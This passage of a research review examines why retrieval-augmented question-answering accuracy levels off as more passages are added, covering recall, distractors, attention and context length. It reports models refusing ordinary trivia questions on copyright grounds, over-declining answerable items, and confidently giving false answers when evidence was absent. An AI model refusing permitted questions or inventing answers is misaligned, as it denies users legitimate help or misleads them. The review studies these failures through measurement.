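Every model gained a great deal over the first 13 chunks, but their results diverged after that. GPT-4 lost almost 19 points between 8,000 and 125,000 tokens, while the newer GPT-4o gained nearly five. Most models peaked around 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Leng and colleagues also cite Jin and colleagues, who found the same year that more passages steadily helped Gemini 1.5 Pro but not three smaller open models.

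The averages don't describe one-hop questions well, though. On FinanceBench, the retriever was still finding new gold passages at 96,000 tokens, so a good reader model could keep improving. On Natural Questions, it found a gold passage for 99.2% of the questions within five chunks and for all of them within 13. Every later chunk could only repeat evidence the model already had or distract it. Recall was this high partly because the collection held only 7,369 documents. A search of all Wikipedia would have had to separate the gold passages from many more similar passages.

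Both Gemini 1.5 models still scored above 85% on Natural Questions at two million tokens. The long plateau this suggests is less certain for Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google's safety filter blocked some of its prompts, more of them as the prompts grew, and the researchers left blocked questions out of the score. Its scores at different lengths therefore don't all cover the same questions, and the excluded ones may have been harder or easier than the rest.

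Accuracy can fall as prompts get longer for reasons unrelated to finding the right passage. At longer lengths, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on copyright grounds, for example when asked who played Mrs Warboys in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*. Mistral's open model Mixtral sometimes repeated a single Chinese character, and Databricks' own DBRX summarised the passages without answering the question. These models failed to follow instructions in a long prompt, which a change in training might fix without making them better at reading.

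### A reader that kept gaining

One older system gained from far more than 20 passages on the same two benchmarks. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) built a reader called Fusion-in-Decoder from Google's T5 models and trained it separately on each benchmark. Its encoder processed each 100-word passage separately, together with the question, and its decoder then generated the answer from all the encoded passages at once. Because the encoder processed the passages separately, its computation grew in proportion to their number. It would have grown with the square of their number if the encoder had processed them all together.

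Raising the number of retrieved passages, k, from 10 to 100 improved Fusion-in-Decoder's exact match by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA. Most earlier readers, which could only copy a span of text from a passage, had peaked at 10 to 20 passages. Fusion-in-Decoder used Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, whose recall on Natural Questions was seven points higher at k = 100 than at k = 20, so the later passages did contain new information.

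The reader's accuracy depended heavily on the number of passages used in training. Izacard and Grave trained versions of the model on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 passages per question, then tested all of them with 100. On Natural Questions, the version trained on 5 scored 37.8% and the version trained on 100 scored 46.5%. After a further 1,000 training steps with 100 passages, the first version reached 45.0%. The questions, retriever and test passages were the same for every version, so the original gap of nearly nine points came from the difference in training.

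This counts against the idea that gains on one-hop questions level off early by their nature, because then no reader should have gained much after the first 10 or 20 passages. But the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash is loose. The model in the sweep had only 220 million parameters and could have remembered few answers, so it had more to gain from text. The sweep also stopped at 100 passages.

### Sweeps on newer models

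Nobody seems to have published tests of the leading models of 2026 on Natural Questions or TriviaQA with varying numbers of retrieved passages, perhaps because both benchmarks are saturated. The recent evidence comes from smaller models and from related tasks.

The closest match is *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026), which used Natural Questions with an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model. Answer quality dropped once the retrieved text went beyond about 2,500 tokens, roughly the length of 25 passages from the 2023 sweep by Liu and colleagues. Measures of whether an answer had the right meaning peaked with short contexts, while exact match peaked with longer ones, so two teams using different measures could pick different values of k from the same outputs.

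Gains also leveled off in other 2026 tests, though not on purely one-hop questions. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raising k increased the share of prompts containing the gold passage from 69.9% to 79.6%, but the answers did not consistently improve. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* tested models that read images of document pages. Accuracy climbed steeply up to about ten retrieved pages. With 20 pages, Claude Sonnet did worse than with ten, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gained at most 0.8 points while using twice as many input tokens.

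Stronger models seem able to find a single fact in a long text almost every time. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) planted one sentence in book text of 10,000 to one million characters and asked a question about it. In texts of up to 100,000 characters, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at or near 100% on the one-hop versions. Each setting had only about 16 questions, so each question was worth 6.25 points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. Random book text is also easier to ignore than hard negatives. The study did vary the number of passages (k) from 4 to 200, but on multi-hop questions.

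In 2026, accuracy gains still level off early, at around ten pages or a few thousand tokens, and the clearest improvement has been in accuracy beyond that point. This is roughly what one would expect if the retriever usually ranks the gold passage near the top. A better reader can then avoid losing accuracy as the prompt grows, but the added passages give it little new evidence.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) suggests that the bend may also matter less than it did, because the strongest models get almost all the easy questions right. It tested eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 questions about single scientific papers. Some questions were lookups that a single passage can answer, such as what a study's sample size was. A Gemini model graded factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and no model averaged below 4.829 on the lookups.

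Imran and Solanky call lookups "partially saturated", and "partially" is fair because scores varied more on a check of whether the passages the models quoted occurred in the paper. The lowest model scored 70.3% on that check for lookups. The grading may also be generous, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and was one of the models tested. The benchmark originally contained only lookups, and its makers added multi-hop questions and questions with false premises after they saw the scores bunch together at the top.

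## Splitting accuracy into finding the passage and reading it

A flat stretch in an accuracy curve can hide gains in retrieval that losses in reading cancel out. Separating the two takes three quantities. R(k) is recall at k, h(k) is the reader's accuracy on questions with a gold passage among the top k, and m(k) is its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

A(k) = R(k) × h(k) + (1 − R(k)) × m(k)

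If recall (R) is 80%, and accuracy is 65% when the gold passage is retrieved (h) and 20% when it is not (m), overall accuracy is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 20 = 56%. The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't explain the errors, but it helps locate them. A low R is a retrieval problem and a low h is a reading problem. A high m means that the model remembers answers, guesses well, or finds evidence that nobody labelled as gold.

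### When another passage helps

Let R, h and m be the values at one k, and R′, h′ and m′ the values at a larger k. Subtracting one accuracy from the other and rearranging gives

A′ − A = (R′ − R)(h′ − m′) − R(h − h′) − (1 − R)(m − m′)

The first term is the gain from new recall, because the reader now answers the newly covered questions at the rate h′ instead of m′. The second is the loss on questions that already had their gold passage, and the third is the loss on questions that lacked one. Extra passages help only if the gain exceeds the two losses combined.

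In the example above, suppose that more passages raise recall from 80% to 84% and leave m at 20%. A fall in h from 65% to 62.9% then cancels the gain, because the fall affects 80% of the questions and the new recall only 4%. Curves tend to level off early because the retriever finds most gold passages near the top, so further passages soon add little recall, while any harm to reading affects nearly every question.

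Recall cannot fall as k rises, so a real drop in accuracy has to come from h or m. *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?* (2020) reports such a drop on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. The reader that Karpukhin and colleagues trained was most accurate with 30 documents, and its accuracy fell steadily as the number rose to 2,000.

*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule to decide whether to retrieve at all. It assumes that m is zero, so retrieval helps only if R × h is greater than closed-book accuracy. With three retrieved passages, the exact-match accuracy of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rose from 27.4% to 37.6% on Natural Questions but fell from 25.4% to 22.9% on WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions. Setting m to zero is convenient but often wrong, as the measurements below show.

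### Natural Questions at 50, 100 and 200 pages

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, report recall and accuracy at the same values of k, which is enough to estimate h. Their questions come from KILT, in which Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) matched eleven datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia. BM25 ranked whole Wikipedia pages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro read the top 50, 100 or 200 at once. They prompted the model to answer only from those pages, name the page it used, and reply that the answer was not found if the pages didn't contain it.

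Wang and colleagues don't report h or m at each k. For an assumed value of m, the formula gives h = (A − (1 − R) × m) / R. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Pages read | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75.8 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Exact match | 55.9 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| h, if m is 0% | 73.8 | 69.8 | 65.4 |
| h, if m is 20% | 67.4 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| h, if m is 40% | 61.0 | 61.0 | 59.4 |

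With m at 20%, going from 50 to 100 pages gains 2.8 points from new recall and loses 1.5 points from worse reading. Going from 100 to 200 pages gains 2.2 points and loses 2.5. The curve looks flat because the gains and losses are about the same size.

This result depends on the assumption that m is 20%. The higher m is, the less h falls between 50 and 200 pages, and at an m of about 49% the fall disappears. The true m may also change with k. But h at 200 pages cannot be above 65.4%, which is its value if every correct answer came from a question with a gold page. If m at 50 pages was below about 26%, h at 50 pages was above 65.4%, so h must have fallen by 200 pages, whatever m was at that point.

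The small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. KILT's test set has 1,444 items from Natural Questions, so if Wang and colleagues used them all, the drop from 57.2% to 56.9% is about four questions. The estimated fall in h is more secure. It does not depend on a real drop in accuracy, because recall rose by 11 points and accuracy by only one.

### How often models answer correctly without the gold passage

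Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, measured something close to m. They gave models the top five Wikipedia passages for each question. When none of the passages contained a listed answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 4.5% of questions right on Natural Questions and 14.3% on TriviaQA. Its closed-book accuracy over all questions was 29.7% on Natural Questions and 58.9% on TriviaQA. If m were 4.5% in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, h would have fallen from about 72% to 65%.

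Closed-book accuracy is therefore a poor stand-in for m, partly because retrieved text can override what the model knows. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that on 10% of all questions, GPT-3 was right from memory but wrong with retrieval. For these questions, the top document contained the answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% for all questions. The other reason is that questions on which the retriever fails may be harder for the model too.

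The value of m also varies widely between collections. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin et al., 2026) reports results on questions for which the prompt lacked some of the gold evidence. Models still answered 35% to 71% of these questions correctly on collections of well-known documents, but none on PubLayNet, which consists of pages from biomedical articles.

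### Harder questions can look like distraction

A falling h does not prove that extra pages distract the reader, because the questions it covers change with k. At 50 pages, h covers only questions whose gold page ranks in the top 50. At 200 pages, it also covers those whose gold page ranks between 51 and 200, which lowers h if those questions are harder to answer.

The fall in h on Natural Questions could happen without any distraction. Suppose m stays at 20% and the reader does exactly as well with 200 pages as with 50 on every question whose gold page ranks in the top 50. Another 11.2% of questions have their gold page ranked between 51 and 200. If the reader answers 29% of those correctly, h falls from 67.4% to 62.4%, as in the table.

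Some evidence suggests that the same questions are hard for both retriever and reader. In *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems*, Gabburo, Jedema and colleagues (2024) scored questions by how completely the retrieved documents covered what was needed. The scores correlated strongly with answer accuracy on five of six benchmarks. *GRADE* (2025) found that accuracy fell as retrieval got harder, even among questions with the same number of hops. Both results could partly reflect missing passages, which would lower R without changing h. In *PAIRS* (2025), accuracy with retrieval was also much higher on questions that a model answered directly from memory than on the remaining questions.

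Separating the two explanations requires holding the questions fixed. One way is to take only those whose gold page ranks in the top 50 and test them at 50, 100 and 200 pages, so that any fall in accuracy must come from the added text. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with readers from 2022 to 2024. For questions with a gold passage among the top k, it compared each reader's score on all k passages with its score on the gold ones alone. All the readers did worse as irrelevant passages accumulated, but by very different amounts. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 always did better with the passages than without any, whereas Claude 3 Haiku fell below its closed-book score within five passages, even with a gold passage among them.

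So distractors do lower accuracy, at least for those models, but it is unknown how much of the drop in the Gemini experiment they caused. Tests that add distractors to a fixed set of questions can measure their effect better. The effect may also be small for newer models. On the multi-hop questions that Banerjee and colleagues used, GPT-5 reading 200 retrieved passages scored only four points lower than when it was given every gold article among 20 distractors. Some of that gap comes from retrieval, which missed at least one needed fact for 10% of the questions.

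### Why TriviaQA accuracy is higher than recall

On TriviaQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82.9% with 50 pages, although recall was only 66.0%. Even if the model answered every question with a gold page correctly, it must also have answered about half of the others correctly. Those answers came either from its training or from pages that nobody had labelled as gold.

Memory is a plausible explanation, since strong models know most TriviaQA answers and may have drawn on that knowledge despite the instruction to use only the pages. But the labels are also incomplete. Petroni and colleagues used the labels that came with TriviaQA. A program made these by finding the Wikipedia subjects named in each question and searching those subjects' pages for the answer. Trivia questions often describe a thing without naming it, so the article on that thing may have no label even if it contains everything needed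 to answer the question.

Petroni and colleagues paid people to check more passages for Natural Questions, which raised the average number of labelled pages per question from 1 to 1.57.

Estimates of R also depend on how recall is defined. KILT's recall at k is the share of a question's labelled evidence sets that appear in the top k, averaged over questions. If a question has two labelled pages, either of which is enough, and the retriever finds only one, KILT counts half a success, although the reader model has enough to answer. Wang and colleagues don't specify which recall they used. If it was KILT's, their figures understate R.

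A rough calculation suggests that missing labels explain much of the puzzle. If m on TriviaQA was 14.3%, as Park and Lee found for GPT-4o-mini, and h was between 90% and 95%, then 82.9% accuracy would require a true recall at 50 pages of 85% to 91%, far above the reported 66%. Gemini 1.5 Pro is larger and probably remembered more, so true recall may lie between the reported figure and this range. The prompt asked the model to name its source page, so checking those pages for the answer would settle much of this.

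Accuracy on HotpotQA also levels off in the same experiment. It was 50.2% with 50 pages, 51.8% with 100 and 51.1% with 200, while recall rose from 67.1% to 77.0%. So an early plateau isn't limited to one-hop questions, at least for this retriever and reader. HotpotQA questions need two pages, so splitting accuracy into h and m requires all-gold recall, and it's unclear whether the reported figure measures that.

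Even then, the system could still answer some questions in the second group. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined correct answers that a system gave to KILT's multi-hop questions without retrieving every labelled passage. In 76% of these cases, the answer text was in a passage the system had retrieved, and in 24% the model supplied the last step from memory.

### Judging whether the text is enough

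Instead of using gold labels, one can judge the text that the reader received. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive, plausible answer to the question. The judge needs no answer key, and a sufficient context may support a wrong answer. If the question is where Bob was born, a text that gives only his mother's birthplace is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

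Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in its prompt, agreed with human labels of whether the context was sufficient to answer the question on 93% of 115 question-and-context pairs. Checking whether the text contained the listed answer agreed on 81%. Labelling contexts with the model would catch the unlabelled TriviaQA pages, and it also catches gold passages that don't contain enough to answer the question. MuSiQue supplies 20 passages with every question, and the model labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions. Some of those labels may be wrong, since the 93% comes from a small sample that mixed one-hop and multi-hop questions.

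Joren and colleagues split the answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by whether the context was labeled sufficient, on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Memory explains many of these correct answers, but some remained after the researchers removed questions that the model got right with no passages. A model has a 50% chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. It can also combine a fact it lacked, supplied by the text, with another it remembers.

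These rates are much higher than Park and Lee's, probably because the models were stronger and two of the three datasets are mostly multi-hop, where a partial context still helps. Park and Lee also used a different criterion, counting only questions whose listed answer appeared nowhere in the passages.

With sufficient context, the models still got some questions wrong. Better retrieval cannot fix those errors, which put a limit on h.

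### False answers when the passage is missing

A false answer and a "not found" both count as zero in m, but a user may act on the false answer. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro groups of pages from Natural Questions and TriviaQA that contained no gold page. The correct reply was "answer not found", but the model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Some of the answers counted as false may have been right, because the labels are incomplete. Showing the model up to eight worked examples, half of them with "answer not found" as the correct reply, made no significant difference.

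Park and Lee found nearly the same rate for GPT-4o-mini, which gave wrong answers to 53.9% of the Natural Questions items whose passages didn't contain the answer, even though the prompt allowed it to reply "unanswerable". Models that decline more often also tend to decline when they shouldn't. Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma replied "unanswerable" to 52% of those items, but also to 29% of the items whose passages did contain the answer. Training or prompting a model to be cautious can therefore lower h.

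Newer models have not clearly fixed this. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models 300 questions about features of Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after the date of the searchable copy. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. On average, models responded that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time with no retrieval and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved passages. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at this.

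When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on questions answerable from the wiki copy barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra related text seems to have contributed to wrong answers from some models, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the follow-up searches.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval had the opposite effect on abstention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. But they counted all questions, including those that the passages answered, where declining less is an improvement. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that neither the passages nor the model's training was expected to cover.

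According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Setiawan's comparison of prompts found that telling small models to abstain works well when the evidence is absent but not when it is misleading.

When the context is insufficient, 35% to 62% of answers are still right, and a system that always declined in these cases would lose them. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and on how many questions it answered. The label did not improve the results for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where accuracy was already low.

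### Reading the pages in windows

Wang and colleagues also tried to keep the recall of a long list without making the model read it all at once. Their method gives the model the highest-ranked pages first, in a window of limited size. The model stops if it finds an answer, and gets the next window if it replies that the answer is not there. On Natural Questions, a window of 60 pages worked best. The table shows exact match in percent and the average number of pages the window method read.

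| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pages at once | 55.9 | 82.9 | 50.2 |
| 100 pages at once | 57.2 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| 200 pages at once | 56.9 | 83.1 | 51.1 |
| Sliding window | 57.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 |
| Pages read by the sliding window | 76.8 | 65.2 | 70.4 |

The method's gain in accuracy over the 100-page prompt is at most 0.6 points, about nine questions on Natural Questions, and could be chance. The saving in tokens is clearer, though Wang and colleagues report it both as over 50% and as about 1.5 times fewer tokens. Judging by the page counts, the method read about 29% fewer pages than the 100-page prompt and 65% fewer than the 200-page one. The comparison with 100 pages is fairer, because that was the most accurate fixed size on all three datasets. Compared with the 50-page prompt, the method read more text and was one to two points more accurate.

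Window size is a trade-off between h and false answers. Smaller windows contain fewer distractors, but the model has to reject more windows before it reaches the gold page, and a single false answer ends the search. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the method starting with the lowest-ranked pages. With windows of 60 pages, the model faced an average of 3.8 windows without a gold page before reaching one that had it, compared with fewer than 0.5 in the normal order. Accuracy was considerably lower, although the same pages were available. If the model gave a false answer on 54.3% of the windows without a gold page, independently each time, it would get past four of them only about 4% of the time.

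## Misleading passages or sheer length: what lowers reading accuracy

A reader model's accuracy can fall as more passages are added, because of what they contain or because the prompt gets longer. An ordinary sweep over k, the number of retrieved passages, cannot separate these explanations because each added passage changes both the content and the length of the prompt.

Experimenters avoid this problem by putting the gold passage in every prompt and varying only the text around it. Recall is then 100%, so overall accuracy equals h, the reader's accuracy when it has the gold passage, and every condition uses the same questions. The more careful experiments also keep the number of tokens constant and change only the kind of distractor.

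### Better retrievers, more misleading distractors

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, ran both kinds of test on Natural Questions. Their ordinary sweep used Wikipedia passages of up to 100 words and four reader models: Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They retrieved the passages with BM25 in some runs and with an embedding model, e5, in others. e5 found the evidence more often, with 90% recall at 40 passages against 73% for BM25.

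With e5, the better retriever, accuracy rose over the first passages and then levelled off or dropped sharply, depending on the reader. With BM25 it mostly kept rising, and any decline was slight. Jin and colleagues describe a plateau or a decline with e5 for all four readers, although Leng and colleagues cited their study as showing steady gains for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern on PopQA, where recall at 40 was 85% for e5 and 57% for BM25.

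Recall explains part of the difference. With 40 passages, e5 misses the gold passage for only 10% of the questions and BM25 for 27%. Suppose finding the gold passage raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 65%. More passages could then raise accuracy by at most 4.5 points with e5 and about 12 with BM25. This explains why accuracy levels off early with e5, but a sharp drop must come from lower reading accuracy.

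To test this, Jin and colleagues gave a Gemma 2 model, Mistral Nemo and Gemini 1.5 Pro one gold passage per question and a growing number of distractors. The distractors came from one of three retrievers (e5, BM25 or Contriever) or from a random draw. For each question, the researchers took a retriever's highest-ranked passages, excluding the gold passage and any passage containing the listed answer, and shuffled them with the gold passage.

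Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors grew, and it fell more when they came from a stronger retriever. Passages from e5 lowered accuracy more than passages from BM25, and random passages lowered it least. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but still lost accuracy with hard negatives. Prompts with the same number of distractors were about equally long, so length cannot explain the differences between distractor sources.

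Jin and colleagues illustrate the distractors with the question "The south west wind blows across Nigeria between?" The top five passages from e5 were all about Nigeria's geography or climate. BM25 returned articles on a Nigerian people, an ocean current, wind direction, the Gulf Stream and the British climate. The randomly drawn passages included one about a Catholic church in Ireland.

The same example shows a weakness in the test. The listed answer is "Till September", and the filter removed only passages containing those words. The first passage from e5 describes the wind arriving in the south of the country in February and reaching the north in June, which a reader could reasonably give as the answer. The first passage from BM25, which the researchers labelled as unrelated, mentions a wet season that ends in September and south-west winds that bring heavy rain. Some of the measured harm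 may therefore come from readers giving defensible answers that aren't in the answer key, though one example cannot show how common this is.

A cleaner hard negative correctly answers a slightly different question. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the question asks for Stannis Baratheon's castle and the distractors name the castles of Robert, Renly and Joffrey Baratheon. A reader that matches only the surname will answer wrongly.

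### Why this ties the plateau to relevance

Yue and colleagues suggested that the nature of one-hop questions and the relevance of the retrieved documents partly explain the plateau they found on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Jin and colleagues' results support the role of relevance and also show how the two causes work together.

A one-hop question needs only one passage, and a strong retriever usually ranks it near the top. The passages just below it also match the question closely, but most don't answer it. Going from 20 passages to 50 therefore adds few passages that contain the answer and many plausible distractors. A weak retriever leaves more passages that contain the answer further down the ranking, so a longer list continues to help. Gains that level off early can therefore be a sign of good retrieval.

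This is still indirect evidence about the Google DeepMind experiment. Yue and colleagues used a different retriever and a smaller Gemini reader, and their curves never dropped sharply. Nobody has repeated their sweep keeping the gold document and replacing the others with random ones, which would measure how much the distractors lower accuracy in that setting.

### Prompts of equal length

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta made such a swap with two small open models. They used questions from SQuAD and 50-word excerpts from its passages. Each full prompt had 20 excerpts, one of them gold. In the hard condition, the other 19 were those BM25 ranked highest. For the control condition, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with excerpts from far down the ranking. They also removed any distractor containing the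 answer. The table shows exact match in percent.

| | Gold excerpt alone | Gold and 19 hard negatives | Gold, 4 hard negatives and 15 distant excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

The swap recovered 6.0 points for Phi-2 (95% interval 1.0 to 11.0) and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B (−0.5 to 9.5). The Qwen interval includes zero, so that gain could be chance. Containment accuracy rose more clearly, by 7.0 and 9.0 points, and neither interval included zero.

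Even so, the swap recovered only about a fifth of what Phi-2 had lost. The rest of the loss comes from some mixture of the four remaining hard negatives, the 15 distant excerpts and the longer prompt, whose effects can't be separated in this experiment. The effect of the swap also depended on excerpt length. When Repantis and colleagues used 80-word excerpts instead of 50-word ones, Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered nothing by exact match. They suggest that longer excerpts keep more of the surrounding text that helps a reader identify which passage answers the question.

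The four remaining hard negatives may have caused most of the drop in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed one gold passage in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and raised the share of hard negatives among the distractors from 0% to 100%. The other distractors were either one filler text repeated many times or random Wikipedia passages. They retrieved the hard negatives with BM25 and used a language model to discard those that contained the answer in any wording, which is a stricter check than searching for the listed answer.

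The tests used Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. Accuracy fell steeply over the first 10% of hard negatives and only a little after that, even for the largest model, Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first tenth caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every hard negative did equal damage. Each setting had only 200 questions, so this figure is rough, but the pattern recurred across most models and datasets.

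### How similar passages compete for attention

The likely mechanism lies in how these models read. When a model produces the next word, its attention heads, which are small units working in parallel, score every earlier token for relevance and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

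Here s* is the score of the evidence, and the sum runs over the scores s_j of everything else in the prompt. Because the scores are exponents, an item that scores 8 below the evidence gets about 1/3,000 of the evidence's weight, and one that scores 2.5 below gets about 1/12.

Those gaps are realistic. Gao, Chen and Huang measured them in Llama 3.1 8B, in the one or two percent of heads most responsible for finding evidence. The gold passage scored about 7 to 10 above the repeated filler, but only 2 to 3 above the hard negatives. The table applies the formula with gaps of 8 and 2.5, treating each passage as a single item.

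| Other passages in the prompt | Share of attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|
| 100 unrelated | 0.97 |
| 1,000 unrelated | 0.75 |
| 90 unrelated and 10 hard negatives | 0.54 |
| 100 hard negatives | 0.11 |

In this example, ten hard negatives take more attention from the gold passage than 900 additional unrelated passages do. The first ten also take as much attention as the other 90 combined, which matches the steep early drop in accuracy.

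Accuracy does not fall in proportion to attention, though. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu found that accuracy hardly dropped until the share of attention on the evidence had fallen to about 0.35. The score gap of 8 also applies to meaningless repeated text, and real passages on other subjects probably score closer to the evidence.

Gao, Chen and Huang tried to keep the softmax from spreading attention too widely by dividing all the scores by 0.9 before the calculation, which widens the gaps between them. Accuracy fell at every share of hard negatives. They attribute this to the model having been trained only with undivided scores.

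### Neutral text and contradictions

Liu used a very simple lookup task in which the prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." and ended by asking for the code. Liu surrounded that sentence with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences of the same form about other nouns, keeping length and evidence position the same.

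Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the surrounding text was neutral, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when it consisted of sentences of the same form as the evidence. Over 126,473 trials on five models, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text lowered accuracy, and prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention but did not manipulate it, so this is a correlation.

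The drop to 0.11 may partly reflect contradictions in the prompt. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so some of the added sentences gave a different code for the river. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such contradictions on average. The prompt doesn't mark which code is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

Some of Liu's prompts of up to 2,048 tokens contained no contradiction, which allowed a comparison. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Sentences that merely had the same form did little harm. The experiment therefore shows that conflicting evidence lowers accuracy much more than neutral text does, at least for models of half a billion to three billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hard negatives, most of which resemble the question without contradicting the gold passage.

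### The case that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put all the information a task needed at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming, and adding up three variables from a list of 50.

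In a first check, the models could still find the information. With 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited the material word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, about as often as in the short version. But its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues then removed the distraction in two steps. They first replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. Next they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The visible tokens were the same as in the short version, and only their position numbers differed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 19.6 on GSM8K, and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 11.8 and 15.1.

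They suggest this as a possible reason retrieval gains level off. If they are right, every added passage makes accurate reading harder, however relevant it is.

Liu repeated the masking test on two other models and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points on MMLU at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu also added a control that left the same filler visible. In the lookup task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. Masking therefore caused the loss that Du and colleagues had attributed to length. Liu attributes the loss to the jump of thousands of positions that masking leaves between the evidence and the question, which never occurs in training.

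This criticism undermines the masking result but not Du and colleagues' other tests, where accuracy fell even though the essays and blank space were visible. Liu also found that blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, while neutral text left it at 57.5%. Liu reports no MMLU results with visible filler beyond that length. So length may well harm calculation and reasoning in small models, but the evidence that it harms simple lookup is weak.

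Larger models also lost much less accuracy in the blank-space test. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 on MMLU but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model was the exception, losing 67.6 points on MMLU.

There is better evidence that length matters when the prompt contains hard negatives. Gao, Chen and Huang began with 131,000 tokens, 20% of them from hard negatives, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens remained. In a second run they began with 80% hard negatives and removed only those. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both runs. The second run pulled ahead only at the end, when it had almost no hard negatives left.

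Removing random Wikipedia passages helped even though every hard negative stayed in place. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that neutral text does not lower accuracy. But the prompts in this test were four times as long, and real passages are harder to ignore than a repeated sentence. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

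Most of these controlled tests used models unsuited to a demanding system in 2026. Repantis and colleagues chose two compact models as a cheap, reproducible testbed and warn that the largest models may behave differently. The few tests on newer commercial models mostly found small effects or none.

*MUDDLE* (2026) compared hard negatives with random documents of the same length for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Random documents left accuracy close to its level without distractors, while hard negatives lowered it, more so in the longer prompts. Jin and colleagues found the same ordering. But the effect was small and varied between models, and the researchers call their result only directional.

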